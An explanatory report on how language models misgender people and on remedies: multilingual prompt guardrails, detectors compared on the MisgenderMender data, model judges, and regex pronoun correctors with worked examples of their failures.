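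Hungarian is a surprising member of this group because it has one third-person pronoun, *ő*, for people of any gender. Any mistake about gender in a Hungarian summary must therefore come from a noun, a title or some other description, and a check limited to pronouns would miss it.

The summaries' average quality score was 1.7 without the guardrails and 1.8 with them, and Sitaram and colleagues conclude that the guardrails reduced misgendering without making the summaries worse. The average does not rule out awkward wording in individual languages.

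The study used only GPT-4o, now an old model, to write the summaries. Newer models may make fewer assumptions without a guardrail, so adding one might improve their summaries less. Results varied so much between languages that it is worth comparing summaries with and without a guardrail in each language used.

### Why guesses are easier to stop than mistakes

Sitaram and colleagues did not test why mistakes persisted, so the most likely explanation is inferred from what each task requires. A model can avoid guessing a plumber's gender by writing "the plumber", using a name, using *they* or rearranging the sentence. GPT-4o sometimes did this without instruction when it rewrote messages for Kotek and colleagues. It turned one message in which the writer announced a wedding into a news item about a "local resident" and "their engagement".

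The model has much less freedom when it has to get Sam's pronoun right. At each mention, it must connect the reference to Sam and not to Ana, choose the right form and make the verb agree. A general rule doesn't help with any of these steps, and it doesn't supply the fact that Sam uses *they* if the transcript leaves that out.

Neopronouns are even harder for models to use correctly because they are rare in training data. A table of their forms at least includes these words in the prompt, which an instruction not to misgender anyone does not do.

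Part of the fall in mistakes may be a side effect of the fall in assumptions, because a summary with fewer gendered words has fewer places for a wrong one. If so, the guardrails reduced mistakes by making the model avoid gendered words and did little to help it choose the right one where one was needed.

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-following models on translation from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. The models could recognise when a gender-neutral translation was appropriate but could not consistently write one. Avoiding a guess about someone's gender can therefore be difficult in these languages, because neutral wording takes skill.

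Prompts can still secure the right pronoun in English. The declaration about Hayden raised the probability of *they* to between 69% and 90%, even in old models. Prompts are weak mainly when they give general rules that require the correct pronoun without supplying the information needed to choose it.

### When nouns carry gender

In English, "Sam is an engineer" does not reveal Sam's gender. German normally requires a choice between *Ingenieur* and *Ingenieurin*, and the article and pronoun have to match the noun. The English declaration does not translate either, because German has no established equivalent of singular *they*. The pronoun *sie* means both "she" and "they", but "sie leitet die Firma" means "she runs the company", while "sie leiten die Firma" means that several people run it.

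A guardrail for German text therefore has to deal with job titles as well as pronouns. One solution is the asterisk, as in *Ingenieur\*in*, but a publisher that follows official spelling needs another. Often the writer can describe the work instead of the person, as in "Sam Ortiz arbeitet im Brückenbau" ("Sam Ortiz works in bridge construction"), which contains no gendered word.

Rewording of this kind prevents a guess, but it does not give Sam a pronoun. To do that in German, the prompt has to specify a whole system, including the article and noun forms, because speakers have not agreed on which neopronouns go with which forms. Mewes and colleagues tested two neutral patterns for nouns. A vet is *dier Tierarzt\*in* in one and *de Tierarzte* in the other, which belongs to a proposed system called De-e.

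German also needs a longer table of forms than English. For *xier*, the table would have to include the accusative *xien*, the dative *xiem* and the possessive *xiese*, whose ending changes with the thing possessed. The models in the German test almost never produced *xier* unprompted, so a general rule is very unlikely to be enough for someone who uses *xier*.

Italian poses a similar problem, since most of its nouns and adjectives have masculine or feminine endings. One proposal replaces the ending with a neutral symbol called a neomorpheme, as in *ragazz\** for *ragazzo* (boy) or *ragazza* (girl). *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (2024) compares four ways of asking a model to translate English into Italian with neomorphemes. The simplest is an instruction to use the asterisk, and another adds examples of English sentences with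 their neutral translations.

The examples in the two remaining formats contain more than one translation. One format gives a gendered version and then a neutral version that differs only in the words expressing gender. The other gives three versions, so that the model can infer that the last should be neither masculine nor feminine. This approach is also useful for German, where an example with *der Ingenieur*, *die Ingenieurin* and the desired neutral form shows which parts of the sentence should change.

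### Side effects

A general rule can lead a model to write *they* for people who have asked for *he* or *she*. The instructions that Watson and colleagues tested included requests to use inclusive language, to avoid misgendering anyone and to reflect that gender is a continuum. In the two GPT-3.5 models, the average probability of *they* was 77 and 81 percentage points higher with these three than with three that expressed conservative views about language. Half of the names were typically male or female, such as David and Mary, and the prompts gave no pronouns for them. *They* was therefore a defensible choice in the test, but the same choice would misgender a Mary who uses *she*. The line about Ana's pronouns guards against this in Sam's prompt.

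Models may also avoid pronouns. Two of the researchers in the study by Subramonian and colleagues read 2,400 generated texts. Half of the texts followed a declaration of someone's pronouns, and the other half followed a story that used them. The models frequently repeated a name or job title instead of using a pronoun. Llama 3.1 70B did this particularly often for people who used *xe*, although it wrote the other pronouns correctly. These texts contain no wrong pronouns, but avoiding pronouns only for people who use *xe* still treats them differently.

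Stating a person's pronouns in a prompt does not prevent a model from using other gendered words. Given the sentence "Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his", some models still described Elizabeth as a girl. Such additions were more common in texts that began with a name and a pronoun declaration than in texts about people identified only by their jobs. Because the second set had neither names nor declarations, the comparison cannot show which of the two caused the additions. The researchers also point out that such a word would not necessarily misgender a real person, since someone may use *he* and still identify as a girl.

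Finally, an instruction about pronouns can make a model write about pronouns. In the attention-steering experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one biography of a photographer ended with "The text is now gender neutral" and a list of the changes. Subramonian and colleagues found similar commentary in several texts but did not count it. An editor can easily delete a remark after a biography, but a clause within the biography, such as "Ortiz, who uses they/them pronouns", is easier to miss because it reads like an ordinary fact. Sam may not have wanted the biography to draw attention to their pronouns.

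## How can misgendering in a finished text be detected?

The prompt for Sam Ortiz makes a wrong pronoun less likely but cannot rule one out, so an editor or a program still has to check the draft. Suppose the draft says "Ana runs her own team. Sam won a prize for her York footbridge." Both sentences contain *her*, but only the second misgenders someone.

### Four kinds of detector

Most detectors start from a profile of the person, which lists their pronouns, the kind of gendered nouns that fit them and any former name. Researchers have tested four approaches:

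- A word list flags any text containing a pronoun, gendered noun or former name that does not fit the profile. It would flag both sentences in Sam's draft.
- A coreference program first sorts the words of a text into clusters that refer to the same person. Combined with a word list, it flags only unsuitable words in Sam's cluster, such as the second *her*.
- A toxicity filter is a model that scores text for abuse. It gets no profile, so it can catch misgendering only when the text reads like an insult.
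- A language model can read the profile together with the text and give a verdict.

### A test on 1,032 model-written texts

*MisgenderMender* (2024) compares all four on 3,790 English texts about 30 public figures: ten nonbinary people, ten trans men and ten trans women. All 30 people use *he*, *she* or *they*, so the results do not cover neopronouns. Most of the texts are posts on X or comments on YouTube, but GPT-4, Google's PaLM and the open model Vicuna wrote 1,032 of them. Three paid workers labelled each text, with 87.4% agreement. Of the model-written texts, 25.5% misgendered the person.

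The researchers designed the prompts to produce difficult cases, so that rate is not how often these models misgender people in ordinary use. When the subject was a man, one prompt asked for a short article about a woman in his life. Others asked for a sentence that called him by a feminine term, misspelled such a term, or raised the question of whether it applied to him.

Three figures describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really do misgender the person, and recall is the share of misgendering texts that the detector flags. F1 combines the two:

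F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives these figures for the model-written texts, in per cent. The last three columns convert them to counts for a batch of 1,000 texts, about 255 of which would misgender someone.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Errors found | Errors missed | Correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 31.6 | 90.5 | 46.9 | 231 | 24 | 500 |
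| Coreference and word list | 43.1 | 72.2 | 54.0 | 184 | 71 | 243 |
| GPT-4 with profile | 42.7 | 80.6 | 55.9 | 206 | 49 | 276 |
| Toxicity filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 255 | 0 |

The word list finds 231 of the 255 errors (90.5%). Only 31.6% of the texts it flags contain misgendering, so it must flag about 731 texts, including 500 correct ones, or two thirds of all the correct texts. An editor who checked only the flagged texts would still have to read almost three quarters of the batch.

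GPT-4 had the highest F1, but the coreference program came within two points of it and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Other language models did worse. Mixtral 8x7B found 84.0% of the errors, but only 28.5% of its flags were correct. Google's small Gemma 7B found 14.1% of the errors.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a misleading measure for this task. The toxicity filter had the highest accuracy of any method, 74.5%, because it flagged nothing and 74.5% of the texts contained no misgendering. GPT-4's accuracy was 67.5%.

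Precision also depends on how common misgendering is. GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 37% of the correct texts. If only 50 texts in 1,000 contained an error, then at the same rates it would find 40 of them and raise about 350 false alarms. The false alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary biographies, since many of the correct texts in the test also came from prompts meant to confuse a detector. But an organisation should measure precision on a sample of its own documents rather than assume that the 43% will hold.

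GPT-4 was much better on YouTube comments, with a precision of 80.5% and a recall of 90.6%. On X posts, where only 6.8% of texts misgendered anyone, its precision was 53.5% and its recall 75.3%. These figures are weak evidence of how well it would detect misgendering in biographies and summaries, which people seldom write in the blunt style of a YouTube comment.

The researchers then had GPT-4 edit texts in which people had already found misgendering, and it fixed 97% of them, so in this study finding the errors was harder than correcting them.

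### Quotations, questions and other people

Many of the word list's false alarms came from words about somebody else. An article about a woman in a man's life will almost always contain *she*. The list also flagged the comment "Chaz is a lovely man with a deep understanding of woman's difficulties!" because of the single noun *woman*, even though the comment correctly calls Chaz Bono, a trans man, a man.

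GPT-4 made the opposite mistake with a post about the actor Ezra Miller, who uses *they*. The post used *he* for Miller, but GPT-4's explanation was that no masculine or feminine word in it referred to them.

Quotations caused another kind of error. One post quoted and commented on a sentence that called the actor Elliot Page a woman. GPT-4 flagged this as misgendering, but the workers did not. The distinction matters for news reports because an automatic correction inside a quotation would change what somebody had said.

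GPT-4 also had trouble with statements about what someone used to think. In one generated sentence, the writer had once thought of the rapper Lil Uzi Vert, who uses *they*, as a "he-man" but no longer did. GPT-4 flagged the term without accounting for the rest of the sentence.

It is less clear who was right about the question "Do you think Buck Angel should go to the womens changing room?" The workers did not count it as misgendering Angel, a trans man, but GPT-4 did, because the question suggests that he is a woman. Some readers would agree with GPT-4.

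The toxicity filter missed even "It's a she!!", a comment about Bono, because the comment contained no abuse apart from the misgendering. Biographies and summaries are even more polite, so this kind of filter is useless for detecting misgendering in them.

The workers' labels are not perfect either. The researchers threw out a first round of labels because workers had attributed pronouns to the wrong person, and some doubtful cases remain. One sentence labelled as misgendering Page in the final collection describes a woman born in 1846 who spent most of her life as a missionary in China. That sentence may well be about someone else, since the prompt for Page's biographies could ask for a woman in his life.

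Another problem is that, under the instructions given to both the workers and the models, a wrong gendered term does not count if it refers only to the person's past. Taken literally, this rule would allow "she grew up in Hull" in a biography of Robin Hale, who uses *they*. The Trans Journalists Association advises the opposite. Much of a biography is about the past, so anyone adapting the instructions to check biographies should remove the rule.

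### Why coreference programs miss some pronouns

The coreference method found fewer errors than the plain word list because the program often put words in the wrong cluster. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) tested similar programs on 1,440 sentences, such as "The counselor informed the patient that xyr qualifications were in psychology." The program must link *xyr* to the counselor rather than the patient, so random guessing would be right half the time.

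Two specialised programs, LingMess and CAW-coref, did well with *he* and *she*. Their accuracy was close to chance with *they* and far below it with *xe*, presumably because the programs often linked *xe* to neither person. Every system also did worse with object forms such as *him* and *xem* than with subject forms.

This weakness affects some errors more than others. If a text wrongly calls Robin *she*, the program only has to link *she* to Robin, and it usually can. It is more likely to miss a *they* used for a trans woman who has asked for *she*, or a *ze* used for someone whose pronoun is *xe*. A word list alone would find the *ze* if *ze* were on the list. It would also find the *they*, but it would flag every *they* that referred to a group as well.

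The two largest versions of FLAN-T5, a Google language model trained to follow instructions, did better, scoring about 89% overall in the test by Gautam and colleagues, with no large difference between pronouns. Automatic coreference programs therefore don't inherently have trouble with *they* and *xe*, and a newer program might find errors that the one in *MisgenderMender* missed.

### Checking only the first pronoun

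Researchers who measure how often models misgender people often use a shortcut: they check only the first pronoun a model writes after the prompt, as Ovalle and colleagues did in the TANGO test. Subramonian and colleagues compared this shortcut with human judgement, using the 2,400 texts that two of them had read. The two readers counted a text as misgendering if it used a wrong pronoun for the person anywhere. They agreed with each other on 96% of a sample of 200 texts that both had read. For many of the models, the shortcut matched the readers' verdicts less often than that.

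The shortcut missed errors that came later in a text. In a text about Torre, who used *he*, Llama 3.1 70B first wrote *him*, then wrote that Torre's pronouns were *they*, and after that *she*. The shortcut counted this text as correct.

Checking the first pronoun also raised false alarms. In a story about a dietitian who used *he*, Mixtral 8x7B wrote that people are better at writing things down than at trying to remember "them" later. "Them" referred to the things, but it counted as misgendering because it was the first pronoun. In another text, the first pronoun was *her* and referred to a student the model had just introduced.

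The shortcut also passes texts that repeat the person's name instead of using a pronoun. It ignores gendered nouns too, so a text can use the word "girl" for someone whose pronoun is *he* and still count as correct.

A gap test is a poor substitute for reading the text. It conflicted with the first-pronoun check in only 20.2% of cases, but two methods that both report mostly correct pronouns will often agree by chance. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For prompts that declared a person's pronouns, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, so whether a model chose the right pronoun for a gap barely predicted whether it would misgender the same person when it wrote freely.

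For prompts from TANGO, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.76. The higher figures are partly due to the method. The researchers made these gaps by removing a pronoun from the model's own text, so both scores concerned the same sentence.

### How well model judges agree with people

A language model can read far more text than a human team, so researchers increasingly use one as a judge. Sitaram and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the meeting summaries that it had written with and without guardrails, then compared its verdicts with those of native speakers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

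kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Between GPT-4o and the majority of the human judges, kappa was 0.42 for gender assumptions but only 0.14 for gender mistakes. The human judges' agreement with each other averaged 0.75 across all the questions they answered.

An invented example shows how low 0.14 is. Suppose people find a mistake in 20 of 100 summaries and the judge also flags 20. If the judge picked its 20 at random, the two would still agree on about 68 summaries, mostly ones that neither had flagged. With a kappa of 0.14, they would agree on about 72, but the judge would have found only about 6 of the 20 mistakes. With a kappa of 0.75, it would have found 16.

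In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, GPT-4o's evaluation showed an improvement with the guardrails, although the native speakers had found more gender mistakes. A company that relied on that evaluation would have introduced guardrails that made the text worse in those languages.

The wording of GPT-4o's prompt may explain part of the gap. The human judges' definition of a gender mistake included using a male pronoun for a nonbinary participant. GPT-4o's prompt defined a mistake as referring to someone by a different gender when the transcript gives a specific gender "(male/female)". A model that followed this definition closely would miss the misgendering of nonbinary people. With earlier versions of the prompt, GPT-4o counted assumptions as mistakes, so the researchers repeated the definition several times.

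They also asked GPT-4o to compare each pair of summaries and choose the one with fewer or no mistakes. It preferred the guardrail version in every language. But in the published prompt, they actually asked which summary avoids gender assumptions, the problem that the guardrails reduced most. The result is therefore poor evidence that the guardrails reduced mistakes.

When GPT-4o compared the summaries for general quality, it chose whichever came first. This did not happen in the comparisons about gender, but it is a reason to run any side-by-side check twice, reversing the order the second time.

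Using GPT-4o to judge its own summaries adds another risk. If it mistook one speaker in a transcript for another when writing a summary, it could make the same mistake when judging it.

### Easier questions for a judge

Model judges do better on narrower questions. Savoldi and colleagues used them to decide whether a translation was gender-neutral, which requires no knowledge of anyone's pronouns. The judge labelled each phrase that referred to a person, then called the sentence neutral only if all those phrases were. On 1,000 translations that people had labelled, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o judged 92% correctly and Qwen2.5-72B 85%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 96% for Spanish but 89% for German and Greek.

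Kotek and colleagues also asked their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only to identify which pronouns the rewritten text used for the main person. The judge received the original message, the rewritten text and a description of that person, including their correct pronoun. A fixed rule then determined whether the pronouns it identified were acceptable. The researchers checked the labels by hand and note that texts of about 65 words are easier for a judge than longer ones.

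Both designs separate finding the words about a person from deciding whether those words are acceptable. A checker for Sam's biography could do the same. The model would list every pronoun, title and gendered noun with the person it refers to, and an ordinary program would compare the list with Sam's and Ana's profiles. An editor could then see why the checker had flagged a sentence. Neither study tested whether this works better than asking the model directly if a text misgenders someone, but it would at least avoid putting a vague definition of misgendering in the prompt.

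### What newer models might change

GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the detectors tested most thoroughly in these studies, are now old models. The most recent evidence, Hartmann's November 2026 test, covers only one part of the task, which is telling singular *they* from plural *they*. The best model did this more accurately than a majority vote of human readers. A detector needs this ability to recognise that "they won a prize" refers to Sam and not to both siblings, or that a rewrite has turned one person into a group.

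Linking every pronoun in a long text to the right person is harder. In a 2025 competition that Hartmann describes, specialised coreference programs clearly beat systems based on language models. They were also much faster, and one needed 16 minutes for data that took a language model about a day and a half. For an organisation that checks thousands of documents, a language model may be practical only for texts that a word list has already flagged. This would remove many false alarms, but errors that the list missed would never reach the model.

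Sometimes the text doesn't show for certain whether a pronoun is wrong. In "Sam met Ana before she spoke", *she* probably refers to Ana, but it could be a mistaken pronoun for Sam. Hartmann cites a 2025 study by Shore and colleagues in which language models could either resolve clear sentences accurately or recognise ambiguous ones, but not both. When asked whom a pronoun referred to, they tended to pick someone even if the sentence left it open. Limiting a checker to "misgendering" or "no misgendering" encourages such guesses. If it could also answer "unclear", it could pass the sentence to an editor who can ask what happened.

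## What can regular expressions correct, and what do they break?

The simplest way to correct a wrong pronoun is to use regular expressions to find its forms in a draft and replace them with those of the right pronoun. This corrects some drafts perfectly, but in others it produces ungrammatical sentences or misgenders somebody whose pronouns were right.

### A small corrector

Suppose Sam Ortiz, who uses *they*, runs a university research group. A model writes: "She has led the group since 2021, and her students call her demanding. Her sister, Ana, says she is proud." Ana uses *she*, and she is the one who is proud.

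A simple corrector for Sam needs two tables and three steps:

```
pronouns:  she → they   her → their   hers → theirs   herself → themself
verbs:     is → are     was → were    has → have      does → do

Step 1. Expand contractions.
    If "she's" comes before "been", "got" or a word ending in "-ed",
        write "she has".
    Otherwise write "she is".

Step 2. Replace pronouns.
    For each whole word that is in the pronoun table:
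        write the new form with the same capitals as the old one
        record the old word, the new word and the sentence

Step 3. Repair verbs.
    For each "they" written in step 2, look at the next word:
        if it is in the verb table, replace it
        if it is another verb ending in "-s", write its plural form
```

Whole-word matching matters for nouns as well as pronouns. In *Matriarchy Classics*, Draelos (2026) describes software that swaps the gender of every character in a novel, and recalls that simply replacing "man" with "woman" turned "manor" into "womanor". The contractions have to come first because `\b`, the marker for the edge of a word, also matches at an apostrophe, so without step 1 "she's" would become "they's".

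The same program can handle other pronouns if the table changes. For *vi*, *Do They Understand Them?* lists the forms *vi*, *vir*, *vis*, *virs* and *virself*. Step 3 would then be unnecessary, since neopronouns usually take singular verbs.

After step 2, Sam's draft reads: "They has led the group since 2021, and their students call their demanding. Their sister, Ana, says they is proud." Step 3 changes "They has" to "They have" and "they is" to "they are". The table compares the result with a correct version.

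| Draft | Corrector | Correct version | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has led | They have led | They have led | *Has* belongs to *she* |
| her students | their students | their students | *Students* is a noun that goes with *her* |
| call her demanding | call their demanding | call them demanding | *Her* is the object of *call* |
| Her sister | Their sister | Their sister | The sister is Sam's |
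| says she is proud | says they are proud | says she is proud | Ana is the proud one, and she uses *she* |

Two of the five replacements are wrong, and the verb repair has made one of them harder to notice. Most editors would notice the error in "Ana says they is proud", but "Ana says they are proud" reads like an ordinary sentence about Sam or the students.

A program can repair "They has" with a short list of verbs, but it needs grammatical analysis to repair "call their demanding". For the last sentence, it needs to know both people's pronouns and whom *she* refers to. It can't determine whom *she* refers to from the sentence alone, because the sentence could also mean that Sam is proud.

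### *Her*, *his* and *she's*

A better rule would change *her* to *them* before a full stop or before words such as *the* and *to*, which is right for "Ana called her" and "gave her the prize". It would still fail on "call her demanding", because *demanding* could also begin a phrase such as "her demanding job". Sometimes the right pronoun depends on a later part of the sentence. "The mayor gave her flowers" needs *them*, but "The mayor gave her flowers to Ana" probably needs *their*.

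*His* becomes *their* before a noun and *theirs* when it stands alone. In *The Great Gatsby*, Daisy "put her arm through his abruptly". A rule that replaces *his* with *their* whenever another word follows would produce "through their abruptly".

Researchers have therefore combined regular expressions with other tools. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that rewrites English sentences with singular *they*. It uses regular expressions for *he* and *she*, but for *her* and *his* it generates every possible version of the sentence and keeps the one to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability. The program still made more mistakes in sentences about women than in sentences about men, and the researchers noticed that GPT-2 had trouble with *her* in some contexts.

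Draelos's software also leaves this choice to a language model, but doesn't let the model edit the sentence. A rule replaces *her* with the placeholder "him/his", the model returns a list of its choices, and another rule inserts them. The program logs any answer that isn't one of the permitted options, but it can't catch a permitted option that is wrong in context. In the swapped *Gatsby*, where Daisy is David, the software produced "David put his arm through her abruptly", and Draelos had to change *her* to *hers* by hand.

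*She's* can mean "she is" or "she has". Step 1 of Sam's corrector handles "She's worked in Leeds" correctly, but turns "She's admired by her students" into "They have admired by their students". *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) tested a rule-based program that made the opposite mistake, changing "He's worked" to "They are worked". *She'd* can mean "she had" or "she would", but replacing it with *they'd* works in both cases because *they'd* has the same two meanings.

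How much a program has to work out depends on both the pronoun in the draft and the one that should replace it:

| Replacement | Words with two possible replacements | Do verbs change? |
|---|---|---|
| *she* → *they* | *her* (them, their), *she's* (they're, they've) | Yes |
| *he* → *they* | *his* (their, theirs), *he's* (they're, they've) | Yes |
| *she* → *he* | *her* (him, his) | No |
| *he* → *she* | *his* (her, hers) | No |
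| *she* → *xe* | *her* (xem, xyr) | No |
| *they* → *she* or *xe* | None | Yes |

The last row looks easy, but *they* in the draft may refer to a group.

Even published test material can contain the wrong pronoun form. Shan and colleagues used a prompt in which a janitor is a writer and "aer gained some fame for aer debut novel". The first *aer* should be *ae*, the subject form, but the second is correct.

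### Verbs near and far

Step 3 checks only the word after *they*. It needs a list of verbs, because removing every final *-s* would turn "she always writes" into "they alway writes". With the list, it would leave *always* alone but still produce "they always writes". The corrector could skip common adverbs, but it would still miss verbs further away, so "She writes and teaches" would become "They write and teaches".

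Changing every singular verb in a sentence can also change verbs whose subject isn't the pronoun. Sun and colleagues give the example "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up". When *he* becomes *they*, *grows* has to become *grow*, but *is* has to stay because its subject is *dream*. Changing every *has* to *have* would produce "Sam have led the group". In questions the verb can come before the pronoun, so a rule that only changes verbs after the pronoun would turn "Does she know Ana?" into "Does they know Ana?"

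Sun and colleagues chose which verbs to change using a dependency parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate, including which subject each verb belongs to. This worked for a question beginning "Does she know", but "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" wrongly became "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark".

Vanmassenhove and colleagues used a parser for *his* but gave the verbs to LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. They then counted the errors in three collections of sentences:

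| Error | 3,167 constructed sentences | 500 film and TV subtitles | 500 Reddit sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb does not agree | 9 | 16 | 11 |
| Wrong part of speech, as with *her* | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| *'s* read as "is" instead of "has" | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Unrelated correction by the grammar checker | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Other | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 21 | 24 | 43 |

In the subtitles and Reddit sentences, verbs caused more errors than anything else. The grammar checker also made changes unrelated to gender, such as replacing *cause* with *because*, although the researchers had limited it to grammar mistakes.

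The reported word error rate for the Reddit result is 0.52%, which is roughly the share of words that someone would have to change to get the right text. That corresponds to 43 errors in 500 sentences, or about one every twelve sentences, which is not an unusual length for a biography. The word error rate looks small because most words in a sentence need no change in the first place. Sun and colleagues report a similar rate for their rules, 0.63%, compared with 12.40% for unedited sentences.

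Writing the draft in the past tense avoids most of these errors. For the same reason, Gautam and colleagues used the past tense for verbs after subject pronouns in test sentences meant to fit *he*, *she*, *xe* and *they*.

A grammar checker can also undo a correct replacement. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin, 2023) reports tests of three systems for correcting English, all now several years old. Two of its examples of harmful corrections are "They are a linguist" changed to "They are linguists", and "I asked Alex their phone number" changed to "I asked Alex his phone number". The systems' scores fell by 6 to 10 percentage points on sentences rewritten with singular *they*, but changed by less than one point when *he* and *she* were swapped. Running a grammar checker before the pronoun corrector is therefore safer than running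 it after.

### Other people and groups

Sam's corrector changed Ana's pronoun because it replaces every *she*. The programs by Sun and colleagues and by Vanmassenhove and colleagues also can't change the pronouns of only one person in a sentence. This is acceptable when the aim is a text without gendered pronouns, but in a biography that mentions both Sam and Ana, it misgenders Ana.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* includes the sentence "She saw her play baseball", whose neutral version is "They saw them play baseball". "She" and "her" must be different people here. If only one of them uses *they*, a regular expression can't determine whether the sentence should begin "They saw her" or "She saw them".

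Lund and colleagues checked more carefully whom each pronoun referred to. They wanted training sentences in which *they* clearly meant one person, so their software replaced *he* or *she* only if a coreference program had linked the pronoun to a singular noun or name. Adding this step to Sam's corrector would probably keep Ana's pronouns correct in many sentences. But coreference programs also make mistakes, and even a human reader who doesn't know the sisters would struggle to tell whom "she" refers to in "Ana says she is proud."

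Replacement can also make a clear text ambiguous without introducing a grammatical error. "She told her students that she had won" becomes "They told their students that they had won", which could mean that either Sam or the students won. Gautam and colleagues had a similar problem when they wrote about an adviser and a student meeting to discuss "their future", which could mean a future together. The prompt for Sam's biography included an instruction to use names in such cases, but the corrector has no rule for that.

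The reverse problem occurs when a draft uses *they* for someone with another pronoun. Suppose a draft about a teacher who uses *xe* says "Their students say they enjoy the course". Replacing every form and correcting the verb produces "Xyr students say xe enjoys the course". The first replacement is right, but the second changes a report of the students' opinion into one of the teacher's.

### Words that should stay as they are

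An editor has to decide how to handle quotations. Suppose the draft quotes Ana as saying of Sam, "She was always going to build bridges." Changing the pronoun would attribute words to Ana that she did not use, but leaving it would print the wrong pronoun for Sam. The editor could paraphrase the remark or ask Ana. A program can leave quoted text unchanged and flag it for the editor, although single quotation marks are hard to distinguish from apostrophes.

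Titles of works can contain pronouns too. If Sam had written an essay about the film *Her*, the corrector would rename the film *Their*. In a profile of the chemist Robin Hale, it could mistake "He", the symbol for helium, for a pronoun. Draelos had similar trouble with "Count" and "Miss", and solved it by changing them only when they are capitalised, so that "I miss you" stays intact. That rule does not help here, because "He" is capitalised both as the symbol for helium and as a pronoun at the start of a sentence.

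### Nouns, honorifics and former names

A corrector can use a second table to replace gendered nouns, such as *actress* with *actor*, but the entries require care. The list published by Sun and colleagues changes *policewoman* to the plural "police officers", which would turn one person into several. The word before the noun may also need to change, because replacing *alumna* with *graduate* turns "an alumna of Leeds" into "an graduate of Leeds".

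The table cannot show whom a noun describes. Replacing *sister* with *sibling* would correct "Ana's sister, Sam" but would also change "Her sister, Ana", where *sister* was right.

Even when a gendered noun refers to the right person, whether it should be replaced can depend on the rest of the sentence. *MisgenderMender* tested a rule-based editor that replaced pronouns and gendered words, and the editor was less successful than GPT-4. In one sentence, the writer disagreed with people who might think of Andreja Pejić, who uses *she*, as a man. The editor changed *man* to *woman*, so the writer now disagreed that she was a woman. The editor also corrected a former name for Pejić in the same sentence, but the error it introduced was worse than the one it fixed.

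Honorifics are easier to remove than to replace. A regular expression can change "Ms Ortiz said" to "Ortiz said", but changing *Ms* to *Mx* would be a guess unless Sam Ortiz had asked for it. The program also has to distinguish Sam from Ana Ortiz, who may want to keep *Ms*.

A search for a former name can miss a shortened version. In an example from *MisgenderMender*, the profile of the actor Elliot Page lists a full former name, but the generated text uses only part of it. Searching for each part separately would find more cases, but it would also match other people with the same first name and ordinary words that are also names. The program shouldn't change a former name in a web address or a reference number, because the link or reference might stop working. An editor has to find out what the person wants in those cases.

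Sam's corrector would leave the headline "Leeds businesswoman wins prize for York footbridge" unchanged and record no problem, because the headline contains no pronoun. A noun table could change *businesswoman* to *engineer*, but "First woman to win bridge prize" is harder to fix. "First person to win bridge prize" would be false if men had won before, so an editor has to find another angle. Headlines are also so short that *they* can be unclear. Sun and colleagues rewrote a headline about the manager of Manchester United, who could lose his job if he failed, changing "cost him his job" to "cost them their job". The new wording is grammatical, but some readers may briefly take *them* to mean the club. "Could cost manager job" would be shorter and avoid the problem.

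### How researchers clean up datasets

Researchers often need many texts that differ only in the pronouns or gender of the people in them. Several have published such datasets, but none of the datasets below was made with regular expressions alone.

In *SynthBio*, Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) had a language model write biographies of invented people. They assigned each person a gender at random (male, female or non-binary) as a proxy for pronouns. Human editors then spent about four minutes correcting each draft, including any pronouns that did not match the listed gender. The editors also discarded 43% of the drafts, leaving 4,692 biographies. The share that used mostly *they* rose from 9% before editing to 23% afterwards, though discarding drafts may account for part of the rise.

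Yuan and colleagues admit that some biographies, especially those of non-binary people, still switched between *they* and *he* or *she* after a further check by people specifically instructed to correct inconsistent pronouns. The paper gives no count of the affected biographies. One of its sample texts, a biography of an invented Costa Rican playwright named Alvaro Ochoa, contains the error. It includes "He received a PhD" and then uses *they* for the rest of the text.

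A regular expression would have found that *He*. The biography also suits automatic replacement, because the verb is in the past tense and the only *he* refers to Ochoa. A simple search can be useful even after careful human editing, since people overlook small words that a program always finds. But the program could not have chosen the replacement pronoun, because the dataset records only that Ochoa is non-binary.

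Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, first had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 550 sentences that began with *I* for other subjects, including *you*, *he*, *she* and *they*. The model made errors, so the researchers checked and corrected all 3,850 sentences by hand. Where it was unclear whom a pronoun meant, they replaced it with a name, as in "he keeps Smith healthy and safe". They do not give the model's error rate.

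*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan et al., 2023) used a word list to swap masculine and feminine words in passages from fiction that each contained two male and two female names. It swapped the names as well, so the program did not have to decide whose pronouns to change. Three people read each version and marked whom a given pronoun referred to. The researchers discarded a passage if the answer differed between versions or if a version contradicted common knowledge. They kept 1,002 of 2,585 passages, but these counts don't show how often the swap failed, because the researchers also removed passages about real people and balanced the numbers of men and women.

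*Bias in News Summarization* (2023) comes closer to correcting one person at a time. It assigns new names and genders to people in news articles that already have coreference labels. These labels let a program change one person's pronouns without changing anyone else's, but a newsroom's new drafts don't have them.

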